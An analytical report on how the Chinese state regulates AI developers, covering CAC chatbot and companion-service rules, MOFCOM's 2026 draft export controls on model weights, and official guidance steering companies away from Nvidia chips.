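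Comments closed on 10 May 2023, and the CAC approved the final version internally on 23 May, according to Sun and Zeng. Thirteen days is little time to weigh objections to a 21-article regulation and rewrite it, so officials had probably absorbed the main complaints while comments were still open, or had already decided to give way.

The record is fuller for the CAC's two earlier regulations, on recommendation algorithms and "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for AI-generated media. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) worked backwards from the finished texts to find where each provision came from. He concludes that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies did most of the shaping, while Xi Jinping and other top leaders gave only general direction.

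Much of the companies' part in making these rules was to supply technical information. In early 2019 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) asked an industry alliance, led in practice by a think tank under the industry ministry, to set up a committee on AI and online content. The committee held workshops with leading platform companies and asked firms to describe their software for making or detecting deepfakes. By then state media had been attacking recommendation algorithms for two years, and officials had punished companies over them. The committee helped the CAC learn about a technology it already intended to regulate.

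Companies persuaded regulators to replace the term "deepfakes" with the blander "deep synthesis". But the regulation that used the new term covered nearly every sort of AI-generated text, images, audio and video, a much broader scope than the faked faces that had first worried officials.

People outside government and business sometimes had more success in shaping the rules. In 2020 a magazine article infuriated readers by describing how delivery apps' algorithms endangered couriers. Within a year, the CAC's draft rules on recommendation algorithms included protections for workers scheduled by algorithms, a provision delivery companies are unlikely to have requested.

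Better evidence of company influence would be a dated submission asking for a specific change and an internal draft showing that officials had planned otherwise. A record of refused requests would be just as useful, because a company that asks for twenty changes and gets only the three the NDRC already wanted has shown very little influence. The strongest evidence would be an adopted change that companies sought and every ministry opposed.

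### When companies resist

In December 2016, ByteDance's Zhang Yiming directly challenged the party over what people read. He told a business magazine that his news app, Toutiao, simply matched readers with whatever interested them and needed no editor-in-chief. The People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, published a rebuttal the same month. Sheehan traces the regulation of recommendation algorithms to this dispute.

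A year later the CAC's Beijing office summoned Toutiao's managers. Within two days the app had replaced its social-news feed with a channel promoting the party's account of events. But in April 2018 the CAC still had app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. The broadcasting regulator then permanently banned another ByteDance app, used for sharing jokes, and Zhang apologised in public.

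The Toutiao case is more informative than the 2023 amendments because the company's business model conflicted with something the party clearly cared about. ByteDance resisted for about a year and then lost on every point. A second regulator added a harsher punishment of its own, although the divided-state view usually treats rivalry between agencies as an opening for firms.

Companies have sometimes refused government demands on matters other than speech and got away with it for a while. *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, an issue of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, cites Financial Times reporting that Alibaba and Tencent declined to give customers' loan data to a national credit-scoring scheme. Ding says that pushing back against the government is part of the job for a compliance manager or policy strategist at a Chinese company. The credit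 case supports him, although the two companies were protecting a valuable commercial asset and not questioning the party's authority over public opinion.

### Before a chatbot can launch

A developer must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This covers almost any general-purpose chatbot open to the public.

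In practice, the process officially called "filing" works more like licensing than notifying the regulator. Sun and Zeng note that by 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the rules took effect, eleven companies had reportedly completed their filings and "received approval" to open their services to the public.

A standards committee associated with the CAC then wrote detailed security requirements, which gave companies a clearer idea of how to comply. These requirements also became less strict. The first version required developers to keep a blacklist of data sources and never train on them, but ChinAI reports that later versions dropped the blacklist.

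Political content gets the closest attention. Specialised CAC teams audit models and check that they respond acceptably to a high proportion of politically sensitive questions, according to the Carnegie Endowment paper. This test allows some failures. Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials may have come to see chatbots as less dangerous than social media, because a chatbot's unacceptable answer about Tiananmen reaches one user, while a post can reach millions.

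The controls that burden Chinese developers also keep some of their strongest foreign competitors out of the Chinese market. The 2023 rules let the CAC have foreign AI services blocked if they don't comply.

### How much the models censor

Three researchers at the University of Southern California asked DeepSeek's January 2025 model, R1, more than 600 questions that Beijing would consider politically sensitive, on subjects including the pandemic, Chinese governance and media censorship. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the researchers could compare that reasoning with the final reply.

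R1 left fewer than 2 percent of the questions unanswered. But more than 11 percent of its answers did not match either its own reasoning or the question, according to *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*, an article in ChinaFile, an online magazine about China. Counting only refusals would have missed most of what these researchers found.

The 11 percent figure could be too high or too low. Models' answers sometimes contradict their reasoning on harmless subjects as well, so part of the mismatch may be ordinary error. But if training has biased the reasoning and the answer in the same way, the two will agree and the comparison will miss the bias.

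On DeepSeek's own app, users saw R1's reasoning about a forbidden subject appear and then vanish, replaced by a refusal. This suggests that a filter checks text after the model produces it. People who download R1 and run it themselves avoid much of the censorship, but ChinaFile adds that some bias seems to come from training and is hard to remove.

### Beyond the answers

Political requirements affect how a laboratory develops a model when they introduce bias in training, but not when they only lead to a filter on an app. The 2023 rules cover training for any model that serves the Chinese public. Developers must use data and base models from lawful sources, set clear rules for the people who label data, and try to prevent discrimination when they select training material.

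Inspectors can also demand explanations of a service's training data and algorithms, as well as technical and data support. Sun and Zeng read this as a duty to provide the actual data and algorithms, where the draft had asked only for descriptions. If they are right, regulators gained an important power even though the final text softened much of the rest of the draft. That power would let officials see inside a laboratory, which the National AI fund's shareholding probably doesn't.

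The rules still leave most technical decisions to the developer. On chips, they merely encourage the use of "safe and reliable" ones. They don't tell anyone how large a model should be or what it should be good at, and they exempt research that hasn't yet become a public service. So control of outputs does extend into training, mostly through data, but it thins out quickly further back in the research process. (Weights that leave the country raise a separate question, which falls to MOFCOM's export rules.)

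### The delayed AI law

A general AI law could remove the research exemption. Officials and scholars began discussing one during the crackdown years, and researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state institution, wrote a model law. In 2023, Sun and Zeng thought this model was probably a precursor to official legislation. They noted that, unlike that year's rules, it seemed to cover more than services for the public.

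The government then put off its plans and kept amending its existing rules instead. Singer and Sheehan's Carnegie Endowment paper treats the delay as part of the push for growth that followed ChatGPT. Because leaders had their own reasons to wait, the delay is weak evidence of company power. In 2025 Beijing promised to speed up work on AI laws and ethical guidelines.

Agencies were still imposing new duties in 2026. On 20 March several regulators jointly issued measures on ethical review, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees and conduct reviews, and some work affecting people's behaviour, emotions or health needs further expert review. Agencies can thus extend their reach towards research without waiting for a statute. Developers may not benefit much from the delay in passing one, either, because a law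 would at least define the limits of the agencies' powers.

### The companion rules of 2026

The CAC's next big consultation was on draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities. The comment period ran from 27 December 2025 to 25 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Chen He, a data-compliance manager at a Chinese securities firm, predicted in an essay translated by ChinAI that AI companies would collectively object and that the final version would differ significantly from the draft.

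His main example was training data. The existing standard let developers train on users' conversations by default, as long as users could reach the opt-out setting in no more than four clicks. The draft required each user's separate consent. Chen asked his readers whether they would agree if the request appeared as soon as they opened Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot. Most people would presumably refuse, and developers would lose a valuable source of data.

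The CAC published the final rules on 10 April, with the NDRC again among the co-signatories. According to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*, the rules bar providers from training on "sensitive" conversation data. If that wording is exact, regulators dropped the restriction on ordinary conversations, and companies won the change that mattered most to their business. But a news summary is weak evidence for that conclusion because it may omit conditions in the legal text.

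ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent moved to shut down features that let users design their own AI characters by 15 July, the day the rules took effect. Tencent acted in June for its Yuanbao chatbot. Alibaba set a shutdown date of 10 July for Qwen's humanlike agents, and ByteDance chose 15 July for Doubao, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*.

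"Forces" may be too strong, because none of the duties that The Decoder lists requires a company to close anything. They include warning people about excessive use, stepping in when they seem addicted, and keeping minors away from content that provokes extreme emotions. But users had been creating virtual lovers, unlicensed therapists and copies of pop idols, and a company that kept the feature would have had to police huge numbers of characters it had not written. Closing it may have been the easiest way to comply. The dates fit that explanation reasonably well, since a published deadline is enough to make companies act at about the same time without any secret instruction.

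Ma and Zhang (2026) reported in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, an article for the party-run Global Times, that Doubao's notice gave "product adjustment" as the reason for the shutdown. An industry commentator told them that the companies might also have wanted to spend less on features with limited commercial prospects. ByteDance stayed in the business, though, and its notice directed users to a separate companion app. This kept the riskier product apart from Doubao, which had more than 300 million monthly users.

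The companies' foreign products could help show whether they shut the feature down because of regulation or because it was a poor business. The draft rules did not cover services aimed at users overseas, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, a blog post by an analyst at a Chinese technology company. If the final rules kept that exemption and regulation drove the shutdowns, ByteDance and Alibaba should keep offering custom characters abroad. If the feature was just a poor business, they should be closing it there too.

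## Who decides whether model weights are released

The CAC's rules govern chatbot output to people in China but don't stop developers from posting model weights online for the rest of the world. Until October 2026, the government also hadn't proposed adding large models to the export catalogue. Developers could publish what they liked unless an official privately told them not to, and many leading developers gave away models that had cost a great deal to make.

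### Why developers published

Liang Wenfeng explained his reasons in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business publication 暗涌. He argued that secrecy protects a company only briefly when a technology is changing fast, that DeepSeek lost little by publishing, and that engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work. He called openness more cultural than commercial. Liang was free to take that view because his hedge fund funded DeepSeek, but other developers had to consider revenue.

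Chinese developers were also starting from behind. DigiChina's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford study of Chinese open-weight models, describes the American chip restrictions and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 as dual shocks, after which Chinese commentators asked how the country's developers could compete at all.

Thorbecke points out in *Why China can't quit 'open' AI* that giving models away won the laboratories attention abroad, let outsiders improve on their work, and made it harder for American companies to charge high prices. But it doesn't pay for training and running the models. DeepSeek's share of AI usage on the software platform Vercel rose from 1 percent in April 2026 to 23 percent in June, while its share of spending stayed in the low single digits, according to the Wall Street Journal reporters Huang and Li.

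Alibaba had a better way to profit from free models. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, argued that developers who tried the company's Qwen models on their own machines would later rent computing power from its cloud. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that by January 2026 people had downloaded Qwen models more than a billion times from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

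Publishing a model's weights can increase demand for the model, but it also lets other companies run it and take some of the business. The developer gains if demand grows enough to make up for the share it loses. In an invented example, publication makes an unknown laboratory's model five times as popular and the laboratory keeps 30 percent of the business, so its revenue rises by half (5 × 0.3 = 1.5). A famous company might only double the demand for its model. If it also kept 30 percent, its revenue would fall by 40 percent (2 × 0.3 = 0.6). Successful developers therefore have a commercial reason to stop publishing even if no official asks them to.

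Official enthusiasm for open models mostly came after the releases. Alibaba had been publishing Qwen weights since 2023. According to Thorbecke, Beijing noticed how well openness was working and then made it central to its technology plans. In February 2025, a month after DeepSeek's R1 appeared, the state news agency Xinhua ran a report whose headline called open source increasingly a "must". But the government's 2017 AI plan had already listed open source among its basic principles. Companies could therefore expect official approval, though such a principle is not an instruction to publish a particular model.

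Alibaba, the developer of the world's most downloaded open models, provided better evidence in September 2025, when it withheld the weights of its new flagship. The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date* describes a model with more than a trillion parameters that customers could use only through Alibaba's own services. In spring 2026 the company launched three more closed models within three days. Officials were praising openness throughout this period, but none of these accounts mentions any objection from them. This suggests that the state had not ordered Alibaba to release its weights.

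### Officials have second thoughts

In June and early July 2026, MOFCOM led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to three people familiar with the talks cited in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The discussions covered both closed and open models, including some unreleased ones. One of the three people said officials also raised the idea of making any leak of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law.

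Huang and Li report that Beijing had regarded the global spread of Chinese models as a form of soft power, but now worried that adversaries could learn from published techniques or turn them against China. Officials were considering a stricter pre-release review that would let them make a laboratory delay publication or withhold a model from foreigners. They had also been asking companies and researchers where China held a technical lead.

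In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its most advanced models, one of which was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. It later lifted or eased the restrictions, but Huang and Li report that the episode reinforced Chinese regulators' belief that governments should tightly control powerful AI.

A journal of the Supreme People's Court had published a possible design for the Chinese restrictions. At a roundtable in May, legal experts proposed requiring a simple filing for basic open-source tools and a security review for more advanced ones. Developers would have to keep the most sensitive models private or release them only within China.

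The NDRC's officials attended the MOFCOM meetings too. That summer the agency's spokesman celebrated more than 10 billion worldwide downloads of Chinese models and praised DeepSeek and Moonshot for their large open models, according to cnyes' *中國AI大模型全球下載突破百億次 算力生態同步擴張*. One agency can hold both views, but a company looking for guidance could have quoted the NDRC in favour of publishing and MOFCOM in favour of caution.

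Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026) suggested that the earliest real signal would come from how the labs released their next models. At first those releases showed little sign of restraint. In July Alibaba promised open weights for Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8* described this as probably an attempt to disrupt the momentum of Moonshot's Kimi K3. In August Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. Both companies had attended the meetings and knew that officials were uneasy. Their conduct is good evidence that MOFCOM hadn't yet imposed an informal ban, though they may also have been hurrying to publish before it did.

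### Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026 MOFCOM and the science ministry issued Announcement 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies to the export catalogue and ordered companies to register exports of those technologies from that day.

The proposal covers 23 technologies in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Six of the AI technologies would face a ban and 17 would need a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The banned technologies would include software that writes and disguises malicious code, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) for defence or core government work, and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class of data in Chinese law. No model would face a ban merely for being large or capable.

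Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists technologies that would need a licence, including the core technology of the most advanced models, some designs for AI and memory chips, and methods for linking more than 10,000 AI processors. Models of any size would also need one if they were trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe an exception for models in which important data make up no more than 0.1 percent, provided that they meet further conditions. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) presents the data and size tests as if a model had to meet both, but the law firms list them separately.

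The registration duty is already law. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or lets a foreigner take control of the technology's Chinese owner, as in the Manus sale. MOFCOM can add other cases. The duty also covers exports that were under way on 16 October, and it lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Companies must report who will receive the technology, where, for what use and at roughly what price, according to etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026).

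ChinaTalk (2026) found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with a temporary register, and suggests that Beijing is collecting data before it decides what to license. A register would also give officials advance notice of what each laboratory plans to send abroad, which they seem to lack now.

In a Q&A published with the announcement and reprinted in full by IT之家, MOFCOM said that it had listened to major companies before writing the draft, that most AI technology would remain free to export, and that it wanted to encourage open source. Officials could cite a cabinet meeting that Premier Li Qiang chaired the same day to argue for or against the draft. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国常会：加强风险研判评估 守牢AI安全底线* reports that the meeting called for both wider use of AI throughout the economy and firm safety limits.

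The last revision suggests that the final text could be narrower than the draft and take a long time to appear. MOFCOM published a draft in late 2022 and the final catalogue about a year later, on 21 December 2023. It cut the list from 164 technologies to 134, and after hearing from industry it narrowed or clarified some of the new entries on advanced technology, according to *因时而变* (2024), a review by the law firm Han Kun. But the 2022 draft already removed many entries, whereas the current one only adds to the list. MOFCOM has also tightened the catalogue for political reasons before. In 2020 it added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless an American company bought its US business.

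### Which models would need a licence

A large model's core technology would need an export licence if the model met any one of three tests. Core technology includes the weights, source code, model design and methods for training the model or running it faster.

The model took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, the same figure used in Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model had reached that figure by 20 October, and that the largest had taken about 2 × 10^25, a fifth as many.

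The model has at least 2 trillion parameters. ChinaTalk, using data from the research group Epoch AI, lists four Chinese models above that size: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two entries for Qwen 3.8. The two Qwen entries are probably versions of one model. The second entry's technical name resembles those Alibaba gives to downloadable models, so the company seems to have kept its July promise.

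**Rank.** At the time of export, the model ranks in the global top ten for overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or some other measure. The draft doesn't name a ranking body, and existing rankings often differ.

The size test matters because most large Chinese models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. A common estimate of the computation needed to train a model is

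operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use × tokens of training data

where a token is a fragment of a word. Qwen 3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which it uses about 95 billion for each token. Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion tokens. If it used the same amount for Qwen 3.8, training took about 2 × 10^25 operations, far below the first threshold. Had the model used all its parameters for every token, the figure would have been about 5 × 10^26, well above it. An American-style limit on computation would therefore have missed the very models that MOFCOM seems to care about.

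Developers can avoid the size test by keeping a model below 2 trillion parameters. But Alibaba announced plans in September for models with 5 to 10 trillion. DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models were still below 2 trillion in October, though ChinaTalk expects their next releases to exceed it.

The rank test gives officials the most discretion. A model with modest capabilities could qualify because it is cheap and popular, or because it ranks ninth in a table of safety scores. Until MOFCOM announces which rankings count, nobody can list the Chinese models that met this test in October. Companies that have to guess will probably register more models than they need to.

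### One model, four routes abroad

If a Chinese company has a model with 2.4 trillion parameters and hasn't yet published the weights, its obligations under the draft depend on how foreigners access the model.

| Route | What foreigners receive | Treatment under the draft | Registration now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access through an API, app or website | Answers only | No licence | Not among the listed cases |
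| Open weights | A copy for anyone | Automatic licence | Unclear in the text, but DeepSeek reportedly registered |
| Private licence to a foreign firm | A copy for one customer | Ordinary licence | Required |
| Deployment on foreign servers | Answers, from a copy held abroad | Automatic licence possible on the developer's own cloud, ordinary licence otherwise | Unclear if the developer keeps control |

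An API lets a customer's software send requests to the model and get answers back. The customer never holds the weights, so MOFCOM doesn't count this as exporting the model. It also doesn't count apps, websites or small versions that run on a phone or laptop as exports.

These categories can overlap. When Alibaba launched its next flagship in November, it listed API prices for Singapore and Virginia, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026). If copies of the model run on servers there, the weights have left China even though no customer can download them. Alibaba would then need a licence for the copies, probably an automatic one if it owns the servers.

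Posting the weights for anyone to download is the most complete of the four kinds of transfer, since the developer can never take them back. Yet the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) proposes an automatic licence for it and promises that companies can go ahead with exports as soon as they report them. Once published, the weights count as public knowledge, and the controls no longer apply to them.

The draft treats licensing weights privately more strictly than publishing them, although private licensing puts them in fewer hands. If a foreign bank wanted to run the model on its own machines, the developer would have to apply for an ordinary licence and wait. But the developer could instead publish the weights under an automatic licence, and the bank could then download them. MOFCOM might close this gap in the final text, or it might have meant to favour open source.

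These exemptions leave developers to decide whether to publish only if "automatic" means that officials must approve every complete application. If officials can ask for more information or leave an application unanswered, they have a veto. The CAC's "filing" system for chatbots soon worked like licensing, and the exemption process could do the same. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) cites the analyst Alex Colville, who says the practical meaning of MOFCOM's expedited process remains unclear and expects the new paperwork to delay or prevent some partnerships with foreign cloud companies.

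### The first registrations

Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered within a week. Stan (2026) notes in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that her publication couldn't verify the post and that neither company immediately replied to requests for comment.

Several English reports presented this as official approval, which probably goes too far. IT之家's Chinese-language report, *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, describes DeepSeek and MiniMax completing their registration, then going ahead with open-sourcing and licensing abroad. Officials couldn't have granted them licences under the new entries, because those entries were only a draft.

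Neither company had released a model above 2 trillion parameters, and no Chinese model had reached the computation threshold. The companies may have registered under the rank test, for one of the other listed technologies, or for a model they hadn't released. Or they may have been unsure whether the duty applied and registered to be safe. That would be sensible anticipatory compliance, since filling in a form takes little effort and failing to do so could displease a ministry.

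The registrations are still useful evidence that officials hadn't ordered a general halt to open releases. DeepSeek reportedly published something it regarded as covered by the announcement, and MOFCOM let it do so within days. But a state-linked account had good reason to pick two cases that had gone smoothly to calm the industry, and it was unlikely to mention a company that was still waiting.

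### Alibaba keeps its flagship closed

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November, the day after MOFCOM stopped taking comments. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, as many as Qwen 3.8, but this time Alibaba withheld the weights and promised to publish smaller models soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson linked the closed release to the export proposal and to a wider effort by Chinese developers to make their models less useful to hackers.

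Nobody has reported an order to Alibaba. The published draft is evidence against one, since it offered automatic licences for open releases. An order that applied to every developer would also have stopped DeepSeek in October. MOFCOM could have instructed Alibaba separately, because Qwen4-Max was over the size limit and DeepSeek's released models weren't. Officials could easily have made their wishes known at the summer talks, which Alibaba took part in, but so far there is no evidence beyond that opportunity that they did.

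Alibaba more plausibly kept the weights private in anticipation of new rules. Its managers knew that officials had discussed limits on advanced open models and that the final rules could be stricter than the draft. They might not have wanted to be the first to test the new system with a big model. Alibaba could also still publish the weights later, but could never withdraw them once they were public.

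The launch date adds little to this case. A flagship takes months to prepare, so Alibaba would have had to plan the launch well before comments closed. If Alibaba was waiting to see what MOFCOM wanted, it would have made more sense to wait for the final text.

The evidence for the commercial explanation goes back furthest. Alibaba began keeping its best models closed in September 2025, nine months before the MOFCOM meetings. Jordamøn links the change to the company's goal of $100 billion in yearly cloud revenue within five years. Alibaba also released early versions of its video models for free, then made later ones available only through its cloud.

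Alibaba also knows from its own business how much a developer can lose by releasing a model's weights. Global Times' *China’s first supernode for 2t-parameter models enters service in Ulanqab* reports that a new Alibaba computing system was already running commercial services for Kimi K3, a rival's model. Other cloud companies can do the same with any Qwen model whose weights Alibaba releases. Because Qwen4-Max is closed, customers have to use it through Alibaba's own cloud.

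But commerce doesn't explain everything, because Alibaba had made an exception and opened Qwen 3.8 only four months earlier, in July. MOFCOM published its draft between then and November, which supports the idea that Alibaba was anticipating what officials wanted. Competition may also have changed, since Alibaba needed attention in July, when Kimi K3 was getting so much of it, but by November was claiming to beat Moonshot's newest model in coding. Alibaba had also grown more worried about criminals using open models, which could be a reason to withhold weights regardless of what officials wanted.

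The launch adds little evidence that official pressure influenced Alibaba's decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that Alibaba would have kept this flagship closed 80 percent of the time for commercial reasons alone, and 95 percent of the time if it was also worried about officials. By Bayes' rule, the closed release multiplies the odds that official pressure played a part by 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.2. An observer who had put the chance at 50 percent should now put it at 54 percent. The same decision by DeepSeek would be much stronger evidence, because Liang has promised his investors that he'll keep developing open-source technology.

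### What would settle it

On 17 November, two days after the comment period ended, Ding and Anderson still described the rules as a draft. Until the final catalogue takes effect, MOFCOM can't refuse a licence under the new entries, and companies only have to register. If the ministry takes as long as it did last time, the catalogue might not take effect until late 2027.

The clearest sign that the state had taken over the decision would be the first refused licence, especially if the developer had wanted to publish and kept the weights private to its own disadvantage. But refusals may never become public, and a ministry reluctant to refuse can leave an application unanswered. Long gaps between a model's launch and the publication of its weights would therefore be worth watching, particularly at companies that used to publish on the same day. Delays can have other causes, however. Moonshot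 first offered Kimi K3 only through its own app and API, which turned public interest into paying customers.

It would be equally informative if a laboratory published a model against clear official wishes and went unpunished, because that could not happen under tight control. Publication under an automatic licence wouldn't count, because officials would already have permitted it.

DeepSeek's decision on whether to publish its first model above 2 trillion parameters may settle the question sooner than either. The company has strong reasons to publish, and the draft would let it do so after a quick filing. If DeepSeek publishes and MOFCOM approves the release at once, the new system is mostly paperwork for now. If DeepSeek keeps the weights private, and Moonshot and Z.ai do the same with their largest models within a few weeks, commercial motives would be a poor explanation, since the three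 companies have different owners and make money in different ways.

The next evidence about Alibaba's motives will be whether it releases the smaller Qwen4 models. If the commercial explanation is right, Alibaba should publish them as promised, because they attract developers without replacing the flagship. If it holds them back even though they fall below every threshold, worry about officials becomes a more likely explanation. As a listed company, Alibaba must also tell investors about serious risks to its business, so its next annual report could cite export licences as a reason for delaying or limiting releases. Lawyers would have checked such a statement, which would make it more reliable than any guess based on a launch date.

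## Whether the state can make developers use Chinese chips

Official wishes and commercial interest conflict over chips, whereas they pointed the same way on Alibaba's closed flagship, which makes that case hard to interpret. Developers want processors from the American company Nvidia, which train models faster and with less engineering work. Beijing wants them to buy from Huawei and other Chinese makers, which need customers in order to improve. At a Politburo meeting on AI in April 2025, Xi Jinping stressed self-reliance and called for "autonomously controllable" hardware and software, according to RAND.

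The conflict is less sharp at Alibaba, which designs its own AI chips and could benefit in that business if Nvidia is kept out. In September 2026 its chief executive called its newest chip the most powerful in China, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. ByteDance had more to lose. Asia Financial's *Nvidia’s Biggest Chinese Buyer Can No Longer Use Its Chips For AI* reports that it bought more Nvidia chips in 2025 than any other Chinese company.

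### Training a model and running it

Developers need chips both to train a model and to run it for users (inference). Training is much harder than inference to move to unfamiliar hardware. Thousands of processors work on one model for weeks and constantly exchange results, so one faulty chip can hold up all the others. Engineers also rely on Nvidia's software, CUDA. RAND reports that Beijing is funding two Chinese companies to develop alternatives to it. For large-scale training, Nvidia's H200 is far more efficient than Huawei's Ascend 910C, according to Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia’s H200 Chips*.

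Running a finished model takes less computing power than training one, and a small group of chips can answer each request independently. An order to run chatbots on Chinese chips is therefore much easier for a developer to follow than an order to train on them. Saying that a company "uses Huawei chips" also means little without specifying whether it uses them to train models or to run them.

DeepSeek, for example, has worked closely with Huawei without giving up Nvidia's chips. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek was training its model in China on a large stock of Nvidia chips gathered before the American bans, while helping Huawei and others develop their next generation of chips. Eight months later, officials reportedly included DeepSeek among the companies that could buy Nvidia's H200s. They would have had little reason to include DeepSeek if it could train equally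 well on Huawei's chips.

### What officials told companies

Beijing seems to have relied on window guidance, or informal instructions to companies. Press accounts of these instructions rely mostly on unnamed sources, cite no published order and rarely identify the agency responsible.

In August 2025 regulators told companies to halt new orders of Nvidia's AI chips. This mainly affected the H20, a weaker model that Washington had banned and then allowed again that year. Sales stopped despite Washington's approval, and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said its share of China's AI chip market had fallen to zero. Some large companies also declined to order the RTX6000D, another chip that Nvidia made for China. They may have been obeying officials, or they may have thought the chip was too weak to be worth buying.

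In August, regulators told data centre operators to buy at least half their chips from Chinese makers. By November, new guidance required state-funded projects to use only Chinese chips, and projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign ones, according to PC Gamer's *Raising a digital digit to Nvidia, China reportedly set to ban foreign-made*. Reuters's sources didn't know which agency had issued the guidance or whether it covered the whole country. Later that month, two ByteDance employees told The Information that regulators had barred the company from using Nvidia chips in its new data centres.

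The biggest clash was over the H200, which delivers about six times the performance of the H20. In December 2025 Donald Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers, and Chinese companies ordered more than two million at about $27,000 each. *China asks tech companies to halt orders for Nvidia H200 AI chips* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that in early January officials asked some of these companies to stop ordering during a review because the officials feared a rush to stockpile. On 13 January officials summoned companies and told them not to buy H200s unless necessary. Officials also told customs agents to keep the chips out. One person briefed on the instructions told Reuters they were "basically a ban for now".

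The ban held for months. In May, Nvidia's chief financial officer said the H200 had not yet brought in any revenue from China. In July, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers if they explained how many they needed and why. That report relied on two unnamed people, though Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, cites a separate source for the planned easing. Companies also had to explain why a Chinese chip wouldn't meet their needs, and Beijing wanted them to use Chinese chips first for inference.

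By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to The Standard's *Nvidia H200 chips reach China in small shipments, FT reports* (2026). Regulators wanted them to keep any others outside the mainland but let them use chips in Hong Kong. Purchases needed the NDRC's approval, according to now Finance's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*, which is unusual in linking an agency to the process. It adds that Hong Kong lacked the data centres and perhaps the power to run many H200s. By November about 600,000 of the chips were in storage there, according to two people cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

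Companies kept looking for other Nvidia hardware. By October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500s, graphics cards for workstations, with a combined list price above $35 billion. The companies wanted the cards mainly for inference, according to dpa-AFX's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent Order Over $35 Bln Of Nvidia Chips* (2026), although officials had asked them to prefer Chinese chips for that work. But Nvidia might fill only 5 to 10 percent of the orders, according to Stan's *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (2026). Buyers who expect such a shortfall have reason to order far more than they need. Commercial deliveries won't begin until early 2027, so Beijing still has time to block them.

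### Which government stopped the sales?

American limits also reduce Nvidia's sales in China, so low sales alone are not evidence that Beijing got its way.

| Chip | American position | Chinese position | Main obstacle to sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | A ban for part of 2025, then permission | An effective block from about August 2025 | Washington, then Beijing |
| H200 | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 | Close to a ban until July 2026, then small quotas | Beijing, until Nvidia stopped shipping in November |
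| RTX PRO 5500 | Permission | No reported instruction | Nvidia's production |
| Blackwell data-centre chips, which are newer and faster | A ban | Of no effect while the American ban lasts | Washington |

Nvidia's H200 chip is the best case for measuring Beijing's influence. American rules capped total shipments to China and Macau at half the number Nvidia shipped to US customers (Federal Register, 2026). Within that cap, Washington cleared ByteDance and Tencent to buy up to 100,000 each, but Beijing let in about a tenth of that.

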